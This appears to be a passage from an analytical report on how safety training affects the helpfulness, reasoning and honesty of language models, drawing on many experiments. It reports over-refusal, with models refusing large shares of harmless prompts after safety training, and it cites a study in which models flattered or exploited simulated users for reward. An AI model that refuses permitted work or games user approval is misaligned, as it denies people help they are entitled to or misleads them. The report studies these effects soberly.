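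The direct effect vanishes completely only because of the numbers in this example. If each unit of $U$ adds $u$ points of helpfulness directly, and $U$ accounts for a share $\rho$ of the variance in capability among models with the same training status, the regression estimates

$$c - a\,u\,\rho$$

instead of $c$. With $\rho = 0.5$ and everything else as before, the estimate is −1. With $\rho = 1$ and $u = 2$ it is +2, and safety training appears to make models more helpful.

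Adjusting for base capability, $B$, avoids the problem. With $M = B - 2T + U$, helpfulness is

$$H = 1.5B - 5T + 2.5U$$

A regression on $T$ and $B$ gives the full −5, because holding $B$ constant removes none of the damage and doesn't compare trained models with untrained ones that had worse data. The estimate is still correct only if $U$ is unrelated to safety training. If developers who do more safety training also have data that is one unit better on average, the regression gives −2.5.

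When safety training starts also matters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the pretraining mix to make models better aligned from the start, and reports only a marginal effect on general capability. For a model trained this way, capability at the end of pretraining is already a mediator. A fair comparison would need copies of the model trained identically until the synthetic text is introduced.

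### Reasoning lost to safety training

Researchers have called the indirect path an alignment tax or safety tax. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, traces the idea to Askell et al. (2021) and to Ouyang et al. (2022), who trained models with human feedback. Lin and colleagues later made the first comprehensive study of the tax, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). They found that learning from human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions, and that merging models worked best at reducing these losses. However, Anthropic's large models largely avoided the tax in 2022.

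The largest reported losses are in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on a Qwen model, using two datasets of 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In DirectRefusal, every response consists of the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. SafeChain responses contain long reasoning before the final answer.

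| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

AIME and MATH500 are mathematics tests, and the last column shows the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the reasoning score by 31 points, leaving the model worse at these tests than Qwen was before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points and removed about half of the harmful answers.

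Results for two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model are less consistent. After SafeChain training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost one point on GPQA, or two questions out of 198, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The LIMO-32B result is not a tradeoff between reasoning and safety, because the training damaged the model's reasoning without making it safer.

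Huang and colleagues' experiment is too narrow to support their conclusion that the tradeoff seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their safety data contained only harmful questions, so nothing in it trained the model to keep solving ordinary problems. A thousand repetitions of one six-word thought may also have taught the model to stop thinking early, which would lower its scores without removing what it knows. The full SafeChain dataset, which its creators had reported preserved reasoning, has about 40,000 examples and includes harmless prompts. Huang and colleagues also used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed examples, and they note that reinforcement learning might give different results.

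### When only one path changes

Other experiments measure over-refusal as well as reasoning, and the two often change independently. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) applied several kinds of safety training to seven reasoning models. The table shows five cases from the Qwen3 family, with harmful answers measured on HarmBench and over-refusal on the harmless XSTest prompts.

| Model and training | Harmful answers | Reasoning | Over-refusal |
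|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, SafeChain | 68.4% to 58.6% | 45.0% to 39.9% | 5.2% to 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, DirectRefusal | 68.4% to 43.9% | 45.0% to 40.6% | 5.2% to 83.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ThinkSafe | 68.4% to 40.4% | 45.0% to 44.0% | 5.2% to 6.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, DirectRefusal | 38.2% to 33.1% | 74.5% to 74.3% | 0.8% to 32.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, ThinkSafe | 38.2% to 9.6% | 74.5% to 77.2% | 0.8% to 2.8% |

SafeChain made the smallest model worse at reasoning but no more likely to refuse harmless prompts, so any loss of helpfulness would come from reduced capability. Qwen3-4B kept its reasoning ability after DirectRefusal training but became more likely to refuse harmless prompts. It refused almost a third of them, a problem that tests of reasoning alone would have missed.

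ThinkSafe, the researchers' own method, reduced harmful answers far more than DirectRefusal did on Qwen3-4B, with hardly any loss of capability on either path. A copy of the model responds to harmful prompts with an added instruction to refuse, and a separate safety classifier discards unsafe responses. The model then learns from the remaining responses and its own answers to harmless prompts. These responses stay close to how the model already writes, which Lee and colleagues think protects its reasoning. Another experiment supports this explanation. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points when it learned from responses written by a DeepSeek model of similar size, so a mismatch in style can harm reasoning even when the teacher is no larger than the student.

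Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, protect reasoning by changing the training updates themselves. At each step they compute a safety gradient $g_s$ and a reasoning gradient $g_r$, the directions in which the model's parameters should move to improve each aim. If the two point in partly opposite directions, so that $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle < 0$, they remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

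$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

With $g_s = (1,-1)$ and $g_r = (0,1)$, for example, the corrected update is $(1,0)$, which removes only the part of the safety update that would harm reasoning. This protects reasoning only approximately, for small steps and for the kinds of reasoning task in the training data.

After safety training, average scores on mathematics, coding and knowledge barely changed for the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek models (65.5 to 64.8 and 73.4 to 73.8), and rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for the 1.5-billion model. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.6 to 85.3 on MMLU. But the 7-billion model refused 47.7% of harmless prompts, up from 4.7% before the training. Adding harmless prompts to the training data cut this to 22.3%, while the share of harmful prompts handled safely fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. The published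 safety scores suggest that the reasoning results come from the version trained without those harmless prompts. If so, the 7-billion model kept its reasoning ability while refusing nearly half of harmless prompts, and almost all of its lost helpfulness came directly from the safety training rather than from reduced capability.

These results may still understate the tax on reasoning, because Sun and colleagues combined safety training with training on reasoning problems, then compared the model with one that had not trained on those problems. A copy trained only on the reasoning problems might have improved more. Their definition of the tax biases the average upward, because it counts any improvement in reasoning as zero tax. If safety training had no effect and score changes varied randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average tax across many models would still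 be 1.2 points. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) avoids this bias by using the difference between scores before and after training.

### How much of the tax is avoidable?

How much reasoning ability a model loses depends heavily on how strongly the safety training changes it. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated ThinkSafe but updated all of the model's parameters, while Lee's team had trained only a small set of added ones. On the three reasoning tests that both teams used, Qwen3-0.6B lost 9.3 points instead of 1.0. Its harmful answers on HarmBench fell to 7.6% instead of 40.4%. The teams' settings differed in other ways, but this looks like a real tradeoff within one method, where stronger training improves safety more but also weakens reasoning more.

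Fu's team then reduced that loss of capability with a method called OPSA. During training, the model writes its own responses and learns to match the next-word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself that has been given a hidden safety instruction. On harmful prompts, the model and the copy differ mostly in the first ten or so words or word pieces, where a response turns toward complying or refusing, so training changes the rest of the model's writing less. Across five models, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 54% to 12%. Reasoning and coding scores fell by 0.4 points on average, compared with 3.5 for ThinkSafe and 4.5 for SafeChain.

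OPSA still raised the average refusal rate across the five models from 0.3% to 11.3% on ordinary harmless prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, and Qwen3-1.7B went from refusing none to refusing 21%. The smallest model also lost 3.7 points on reasoning, while Qwen3-8B gained 2.5. In these experiments, preserving a model's reasoning was easier than preventing it from refusing harmless requests.

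The choice of capability test can hide the remaining loss. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports that, in models that process images as well as text, safety training mainly reduced scores on reasoning-heavy tests, such as the visual mathematics test MathVista. Scores on simple questions about images were largely unaffected. A capability score based on simple questions would therefore miss most of the mediator, which is the change in capability. One baseline in that study, Safe-RLHF-V, became safer but scored only 25.4% for helpfulness on the BeaverTails prompts.

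None of these experiments measures the indirect effect on helpfulness, because that also requires knowing how much a one-point change in reasoning scores changes helpfulness. A user who wants proofs would notice a 7-point loss on mathematics tests, but one who wants help with a cover letter might not. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) sensibly recommends measuring safety, user preferences and task performance together instead of assuming an unavoidable loss.

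### What reasoning training does to safety

Training for capability can also make a model less harmless. Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) were among the first to report this, finding in *Are Smarter LLMs Safer?* that training models on worked chains of reasoning can severely reduce their safety. The three reasoning models in *Safety Tax* are a good test because all started from the same Qwen model, which gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the harmful prompts.

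| Reasoning model | Gain on GPQA | Rise in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 18.2 points | 43.7 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15.2 points | 34.0 points |
| LIMO-32B | 9.1 points | 12.8 points |

The models that gained most in reasoning also lost most in safety. But the comparison includes only three models, each trained on different data, so the pattern may reflect the data instead of the gain in capability.

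Some effective ways of teaching reasoning preserve safety, which suggests that greater capability does not itself cause the harm. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) tested reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to mathematics and coding problems and a penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. The models kept their safety on five tests with adversarial prompts. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) found that when developers train a model further on harmless data, poor training settings often cause the loss of safety. By choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps, they reduced the rate of unsafe responses, which was initially 16%.

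Comparisons of finished models don't support a general rule that reasoning makes models unsafe either. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models: two versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and one of Qwen3-Next. The researchers credit reasoning and self-reflection. But the 32 models come from many developers, so better safety training at OpenAI could explain much of the result. The experiments with a fixed starting model are stronger evidence, and they suggest the loss of safety comes mostly from the training method.

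### Separating the paths by restoring capability

Mediation analysis relies on two assumptions that Imai and colleagues call sequential ignorability. First, no unmeasured factor may influence both whether a model gets safety training and how capable or helpful it becomes. Second, among models with the same training status, no unmeasured factor may influence both capability and helpfulness. $U$ in the second worked example violates this second condition. Randomly assigning safety training ensures the first condition but not the second, and such an experiment cannot test the second directly.

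When safety training changes a common cause of capability and helpfulness, that cause can invalidate the analysis even if researchers have measured it. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) notes that natural direct and indirect effects cannot then be recovered from the data without further assumptions. Output length is a likely example of such a cause. If safety training teaches a model to write less, its shorter reasoning may lower its mathematics score, and its shorter answers may make it less useful to people.

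Controlling for capability also requires similarly capable models with and without safety training. DirectRefusal training left s1.1-32B about 31 points below the same model without it, so a regression on those two models would have to extrapolate to estimate how a model without safety training would behave at a score of 32.

Experimenters can meet some of these conditions by design because a model, unlike a patient in a medical trial, can be copied before treatment. They can give safety training to one copy and not the other. This meets the first condition and gives both $M(0)$ and $M(1)$, apart from random variation between training runs. The missing quantity is $H(1,M(0))$, the helpfulness of a safety-trained model with its original capability. Experimenters can approximate it by training the safety-trained copy on mathematics and coding until its capability matches the other copy's. In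 the first worked example, this would raise capability from 48 back to 50 and helpfulness from 75 to 78, so the direct effect would be −2 and the indirect effect −3.

Because the experimenter now sets capability, differences in data quality no longer determine which models are matched. But restoration adds the assumption that helpfulness depends on how capable a model is and not on how it got there. A copy that recovers its score by practising mathematics may still be worse at whatever else it lost. The restoring data may also contain unusually clear answers. If those add a point of helpfulness by themselves, the restored model reaches 79, and the direct effect appears to be −1.

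Restoring a model's capability after safety training can also undo that training. In s1.1-32B, reasoning training raised the rate of harmful answers from 17% to 60%. Experimenters therefore have to measure harmlessness again after restoring capability, and should probably use a method that weakens safety training less, such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If the restored model has started answering harmful requests again, its recovered helpfulness is little evidence of how much being harmless reduces helpfulness.

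The experimenter can also give both copies several amounts of the restoring data and compare them at each level of capability, to see whether the direct effect changes as models improve. Another check is to restore capability with different data in two copies, for instance mathematics in one and coding in the other. If the two restored copies are equally capable but not equally helpful, the restoring data is affecting helpfulness in some way other than through capability.

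## Training one base model toward different aims

Copies of one base model start out equally capable, so any differences between them come from their later training. If $c$ is a copy of model $i$ after some further training, its scores are

$$h_{ic} = a_i + \Delta h_{ic}, \qquad s_{ic} = b_i + \Delta s_{ic}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the model's helpfulness and harmlessness before that training, and the $\Delta$ terms are the changes the training made. A correlation across released models mixes starting scores with changes. Subtracting the starting scores removes everything the copies have in common, including base capability, and nobody has to measure capability to do it. A stronger model may still respond differently to the same training, so a result for one model need not hold for another.

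### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers trained preference models at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. These models score answers by how much people would prefer them. The training data came from crowdworkers, who either asked for help and picked the more helpful of two answers, or tried to provoke harm and picked the more harmful one. The researchers varied the share of each kind of comparison in steps of 10% and kept the total at about 42,000.

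Preference models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other kind, which means they usually preferred the wrong answer. For example, a model that has learned only to reward answers that do what the user asks will give a higher score to the answer that helps plan a bank robbery. Training on a mixture of the data let the models learn both aims, and larger models were less sensitive to the exact mixture. Multiplying the weight on harmlessness by ten reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, which would be a higher $d$ in the threshold model.

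These results concern models that judge answers, but the assistants trained on such judgements had a related problem. Some early versions recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers blamed their own data. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful answer, so the assistants learned what to avoid but not how to respond well to a harmful request. A flat "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

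Unlike the large assistants, the small ones became less capable during this training. The researchers warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions. This warning matters because most later experiments of this kind use models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

### Four models and 144 simulated tasks

Plaut studied agents in ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but dangerous to carry out carelessly. In one, the user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and overwrote an existing order, which scored 3 out of 3 for helpfulness and 1 out of 3 for safety. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. Safety here means the agent's own actions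 do no harm, which is a different part of harmlessness from refusing harmful requests.

To collect training data, Plaut ran 27 models on every task and had two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, score all 3,888 attempts. He then paired attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points and trained models on the pairs with direct preference optimisation. For a task $x$ with a preferred attempt $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, this method minimises

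$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from the start of that stage, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred attempt more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the frozen copy. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the copy.

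Plaut started from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4 14B. He trained each on safety, on helpfulness, on one and then the other in either order, or on the average of both, with two values of $\beta$, for a total of 40 trained configurations. He repeated everything with three random splits of the tasks, half for training and half for testing. If a model learned from one judge's scores, the other judge scored its tests, so it couldn't do well just by learning one judge's quirks.

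The table averages his published scores over the four models and both judges, for the smaller $\beta$.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Safety | 1.48 | 2.39 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Both at once | 1.67 | 2.13 |

Across the 40 configurations, larger gains in safety came with larger losses in helpfulness. The two changes have a correlation of −0.88 ($R^2$ = 0.77), and within each of the four models the correlation is between −0.88 and −0.98. The final safety and helpfulness scores correlate at only −0.57 because the four models started from different levels and responded to training by different amounts.

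Plaut's headline result is that 84% of the safety gains survived later helpfulness training. He measures this as

$$\frac{\text{safety after both stages} - \text{safety after helpfulness training only}}{\text{safety after safety training only} - \text{safety after helpfulness training only}}$$

which for the averages in the table is $(2.24-1.48)/(2.39-1.48)$. Helpfulness gains, by the same measure, hardly survived later safety training at all (11% and 4% for the two values of $\beta$).

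The 84% is less impressive than it sounds, because helpfulness training did so little. Used alone, it left average helpfulness unchanged and made Llama 3.1 8B 0.3 points less helpful. A weak second stage will leave most of any first stage's effects in place. Plaut doubts that his helpfulness training simply didn't work, but he has not ruled it out. The training did recover about 0.14 of the 0.73 points of helpfulness lost in safety training, which is some evidence that it worked. The finding of opposed changes is more robust, since it depends mostly on the safety training, which clearly worked.

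### Opposite signs in the same paper

Plaut also published scores for the models he used to collect data and for NeMo 12B, all measured before he did any training. Among these models, the more helpful ones tended to be safer. The table compares the correlations, using the scores from Qwen 3 32B for the models without Plaut's training.

| What is compared | Correlation of helpfulness with safety |
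|---|---|
| Individual attempts in the training data | near zero ($R^2$ = 0.01) |
| 19 open-weight configurations | +0.88 |
| All 28 configurations, including nine from OpenAI | +0.39 |
| Changes in the 40 trained configurations | −0.88 |

Ten of the 19 configurations behind the +0.88 correlation are variants of four Qwen 3 models, run with or without extended reasoning or compressed to different degrees. Averaging each model's variants leaves 13 models and a correlation of +0.89, and removing Llama 3.2 3B, by far the least helpful, lowers it to +0.86. The choice of judge matters more. With GPT-5 mini's scores, the correlation is +0.66 for the 19 configurations and +0.53 for all 28. With Qwen's scores, the OpenAI models weaken the correlation because they are on average half a point safer than the others but no more helpful.

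Among the released models, safer agents tended to be more helpful, but safety training made each of the four models safer without making it more helpful. The difference probably arises because released models vary in competence. A more competent agent finishes more tasks and makes fewer dangerous mistakes, which raises both scores. Plaut's safety training mostly changed how readily a model acts before it has the information it needs.

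The Qwen 3 variants offer a partial check on this explanation, because the models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters can run with extended reasoning on or off. Counting both judges and both compressed versions of the largest model, there are eight comparisons. Reasoning raised both scores in all eight, by an average of 0.36 points for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. So one change to a model can make the two scores rise together, while another makes them move in opposite directions. Simpson's paradox accounts for the different signs between and within models, but the sign within a model depends just as much on what was changed.

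### Better strategies that training did not find

An agent can be both safe and helpful on these tasks. Plaut says that an agent that uses its tools to find out how to act safely, and then acts, typically scores 3 on both. One that spots missing information and offers the user clear options gets 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. GPT-5.1, whose attempts were in the training data, scores 2.54 for helpfulness and 2.35 for safety, averaged over the two judges. It is about as helpful as the most helpful trained version of Phi 4 and 0.8 points safer.

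Training on both aims at once should have favoured such strategies, but the way Plaut selected pairs made that nearly impossible. For this version, the average of the two scores had to differ by at least 2 points. The highest possible average is 3, so every rejected attempt averaged 1 or less. Consider how the main strategies fare under this rule:

| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness | Average | Gap to the best possible |
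|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful success | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Reckless success | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total refusal | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Careless failure | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

From this data, a model could learn to prefer careful success over careless failure, but never over reckless success or refusal. A reckless success with a safety score of 1 has an average score of 2, so it could even be the preferred attempt when paired with a total failure. The rule also left only 2,000 to 3,600 pairs per judge, compared with more than 10,000 for each single aim. Plaut names this shortage as a possible reason for the poor result.

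Training on the aims in sequence avoids this defect but has a subtler one. The safety pairs reward total refusal as much as careful success, and the helpfulness pairs reward reckless success as much as careful success. A model can therefore do well at each stage without learning to be helpful and safe at the same time.

The scoring also contributes to the measured conflict. No simulated user replies when the agent asks a question, so asking ends the task and usually lowers the helpfulness score by a point. A real user would supply the metformin dose and the agent could finish. Plaut also removed every mention of safety from the instructions for judging helpfulness, to keep the two scores separate, so a guessed dose earned full marks. Some of the −0.88 therefore comes from counting reckless completion as more helpful than a sensible question.

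The models may still be too weak to carry out the careful strategy reliably, and none is close to the state of the art. Plaut tested one training method on one benchmark, updated only a small set of added parameters, and does not explain what changed inside the models. The study also did not test general capability, so some of the lost helpfulness may be general capability lost to safety training. Repeating the study more broadly would take a lot of compute, since the experiments on this one benchmark took roughly 400 days of GPU time.

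Whether a more capable model would find the better strategies seems to depend on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to satisfy simulated users, half of whom rewarded advice that would harm them or answers that flattered their politics. They measured exploitation as how much more a model gave in to these users than to the others. When the model played a therapist and its instructions described the user as easily persuaded, larger models exploited users less (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84). Safe answers could earn high rewards in this setting, and the larger models tended to find them. When the model was a general assistant and had to infer from the message that a user wanted approval, larger models exploited users more (+0.81).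 Using capability scores instead of size gives correlations of −0.63 and +0.90, respectively. The same kind of training can therefore make the conflict either milder or worse in more capable models, and we cannot tell from Plaut's four models which to expect for his tasks.

### Rewarding safe help instead of refusal

OpenAI changed what its safety training rewards to make models both safer and more helpful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how, when a model is trained to either comply or refuse, its responses depend too much on how a request is worded. OpenAI's o3, for example, gave full calculations for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when a user asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording.

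Their alternative multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, one for the safety of the answer and one for its helpfulness:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose a full answer to a risky question has $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.2$, a bare refusal has $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, and general advice without operational details has $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$. The rewards are 0.18, 0.10 and 0.60, so the model learns to give the general advice. A severe violation has $s = 0$, so its reward is zero however helpful it is. A refusal gets a higher helpfulness score if it includes an explanation and suggests alternatives.

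Yuan and colleagues compared two models that resemble o4-mini and differ only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. The model trained on the new reward was safer on dual-use prompts, about equally safe on harmless and openly malicious ones, and substantially more helpful when its answers were safe. OpenAI found a similar pattern between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, but those models also differ in many other ways.

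The matched pair is good evidence that the refusal-trained model was inside its frontier, but how far inside is less clear, because the helpfulness figure covers only answers that a judge labelled safe. For example, a refusal-trained model might receive 100 dual-use prompts and give 60 full answers, 30 safe and 30 unsafe, each scoring 4 out of 4 for helpfulness. It refuses the other 40, and these refusals count as safe and score 1. Its average is 2.29 over safe answers but 2.80 over all answers. A second model that gives 100 safe, partial answers scoring 2.5 looks more helpful by the first measure and less helpful by the second. Leaving out unsafe answers makes sense if nobody should have received them, but many people who ask dual-use questions have legitimate reasons, and the published measure doesn't count the help they lose when a partial answer replaces a full one.

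Some later work tries to improve what a model says when it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between answering and refusing where it was, and steers the model toward explanations and constructive alternatives. That could make refusals more useful without increasing harmful compliance, but a user whose harmless request falls on the wrong side of the boundary still doesn't get an answer.

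### Training for all three aims

Few experiments with a fixed base model include honesty, and those that do tend to measure something else. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) present AlignX in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*. AlignX tunes separate components for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, then weighs them for each request. The researchers applied it to four models of about 7 billion parameters. They measured helpfulness by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, and harmlessness by the share of unsafe answers to prompts from BeaverTails. For honesty, they multiplied the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA by the share of informative ones, so that a model couldn't score well by evading every question.

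Before combining the components, the researchers tuned each model on one aim at a time. These appear to be the results for LLaMA-2-7B:

| Tuned for | Preferred answers | Unsafe answers | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.45% | 40.20% | 39.60% |
| Helpfulness | 86.10% | 32.20% | 41.72% |
| Harmlessness | 80.20% | 23.25% | 76.85% |
| Honesty | 80.80% | 6.19% | 61.45% |

In all four models, training for any one aim improved the scores for all three. However, honesty training reduced unsafe answers more than harmlessness training did in all four, and harmlessness training improved helpfulness more than helpfulness training did in three. These patterns suggest that the tests don't separate the aims very well, so the shared gains may not mean that the aims support each other. A model that has just learned to follow instructions could easily improve on all three at once.

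A capability benchmark would help to check this, but none of the tests measures capability. Half of TruthfulQA's questions also went into the training data, so the honesty results mostly reflect accuracy on familiar material. Kashyap and colleagues also tested the finished models on HoneSet, whose 930 questions about staying honest while being helpful fit this report's question better.

The size of the improvement also depends on the comparison. The headline 171.5% gain in helpfulness compares 37.45% with 13.79% for an older method called H³Fusion. TrinityX, an earlier method by the same researchers, scores 36.75% on the same measure. With all components enabled on LLaMA-2-7B, TrinityX scores higher than AlignX on helpfulness (96.75% to 91.15%) and on TruthfulQA (98.66% to 91.10%), while AlignX gives slightly fewer unsafe answers (29.35% to 30.03%). The finished AlignX model also gives unsafe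 answers almost five times as often as the version tuned only for honesty, though it is more helpful and more truthful. This is at least consistent with a tradeoff that appears after the easy improvements are made.

An older experiment comes closer to testing one kind of honesty, a model's willingness to admit what it doesn't know. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) trained a model to decline questions when it was unsure of the answer, and two automated judges found it about as helpful as before on requests such as summaries and creative writing. Those requests rarely require facts the model might not know, so the test left out the questions where declining is most likely to make the model less helpful.

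### Checkpoints of a single training run

A developer can also compare a model with itself as training proceeds, which requires only saving checkpoints. But two scores from the same run can correlate just because both change with training time. Suppose six successive checkpoints score 52, 53, 62, 63, 72 and 73 on helpfulness and 58, 66, 66, 74, 74 and 82 on harmlessness. Both scores rise over the run and correlate at +0.88. Yet from one checkpoint to the next, helpfulness rises by 1, 9, 1, 9 and 1 points and harmlessness by 8, 0, 8, 0 and 8. These changes correlate at exactly −1, because whenever one score rises quickly, the other rises slowly or not at all.

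Shared trends can also suggest a conflict that doesn't exist. If over-refusal rises steadily during a run while harmful compliance falls steadily for an unrelated reason, the two rates will correlate almost perfectly, in the negative direction. Comparing changes between checkpoints removes a steady trend, but each change contains the measurement error of two checkpoints, and the comparison may also remove a real conflict that builds up slowly. A second run that differs only in its training data avoids both problems, because checkpoints from the same point in training can be compared directly.

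In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They saved a checkpoint after each of up to 12 passes through the data. They report correlations within runs as strong as −0.99, but these are between the share of unsafe answers and the share of refusals on the same harmful prompts. Both are measures of harmlessness, so the correlation shows that two judges agree and doesn't measure how helpfulness changed. In the five runs trained only on refusals, the average correlation was only −0.29, mainly because unsafe answers were so rare throughout that their share varied by about half a percentage point.

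Their over-refusal results are more useful. After four epochs of training on the most complete set of refusals, the model's unsafe answers on three general benchmarks had fallen from 26.3% to 0.1%, but it refused 74% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 2%. If every safe answer counts as a refusal, discrimination in the threshold model fell from about 2.7 to 2.3. The training made the language model far more willing to refuse and, if anything, slightly worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

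Adding ordinary harmless prompts to the training data moved the model back toward answering more requests. In a run that included them alongside a smaller set of refusals, the model after 12 passes refused 3% of the XSTest prompts and gave unsafe answers 20.6% of the time, averaged over two random seeds. Its $d$ was again about 2.7, the same as before any training. In several runs, later checkpoints refused fewer harmless requests and answered more harmful ones, though not at every step. On these broad tests, the choice of data and stopping point mostly moved the model along one curve that trades refusals of harmless requests against unsafe answers.

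Training on more closely matched examples changed the curve itself, at least for politics. López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts about the same subject, such as a factual question about a refugee policy and a request to argue that its enforcement was malicious, and added about 5,000 of the harmless ones to the training data. On 1,539 new pairs, the two versions had these refusal rates after four passes:

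| Training data | Refused, harmful | Refused, harmless | Implied $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 91.9% | 32.9% | 1.8 |
| Refusals and matched harmless prompts | 87.7% | 4.2% | 2.9 |

The model refused slightly fewer harmful requests, so there was still a small trade-off. But changing the refusal threshold alone could not have produced these figures. With $d$ still at 1.8, reducing refusals of harmless prompts to 4.2% would have reduced refusals of harmful ones to about 54%. A similar addition to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 82.0% to 28.7%, and of harmful prompts only from 85.3% to 81.0%. The improvement was narrow, since over-refusal on XSTest and unsafe answers on the general benchmarks hardly changed for either model in that comparison.

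## How a benchmark study could support a causal claim

None of the experiments described so far both trains copies of one base model toward every combination of the three aims and measures honesty separately from accuracy. A study that did both would not have to be very large. Most of the difficulty would be in changing the weight given to one aim in training without changing anything else, and in measuring the results.

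### The effect to estimate

The study should estimate how much one aim changes when a developer trains harder for another. Let $Y_k$ be a model's score on aim $k$, $w_j$ the training weight on aim $j$, and $b$ the base model. The effect is

$$\tau_{jk}(b) = E[Y_k \mid \text{do}(w_j = \text{high}),\, b] - E[Y_k \mid \text{do}(w_j = \text{low}),\, b]$$

"Do" means the researcher sets the weight, instead of comparing models whose developers chose it. Using the same $b$ on both sides keeps base capability fixed. The effect still includes any helpfulness lost because the final model is less capable.

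The study must also vary each weight independently. When Anthropic's researchers mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data in 2022, they kept the total constant, so every extra harmlessness comparison displaced a helpfulness one. A loss of helpfulness in such a design may come from the missing helpfulness data rather than from the added harmlessness data. One solution is to give every run 30,000 training examples, with either 2,000 or 8,000 for each aim and neutral text on unrelated subjects for the rest. Raising one weight then displaces only neutral text. An extra run on neutral text alone would show whether the filler changes the scores.

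### Three base models and 72 runs

Setting each of three weights at two levels gives eight combinations. Training each combination on three base models of different sizes, with three random seeds each, takes $3 \times 8 \times 3 = 72$ runs. The base models should come from one family and differ in little besides size, because otherwise a difference between developers could be mistaken for an effect of capability.

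The researcher fits one regression for each aim:

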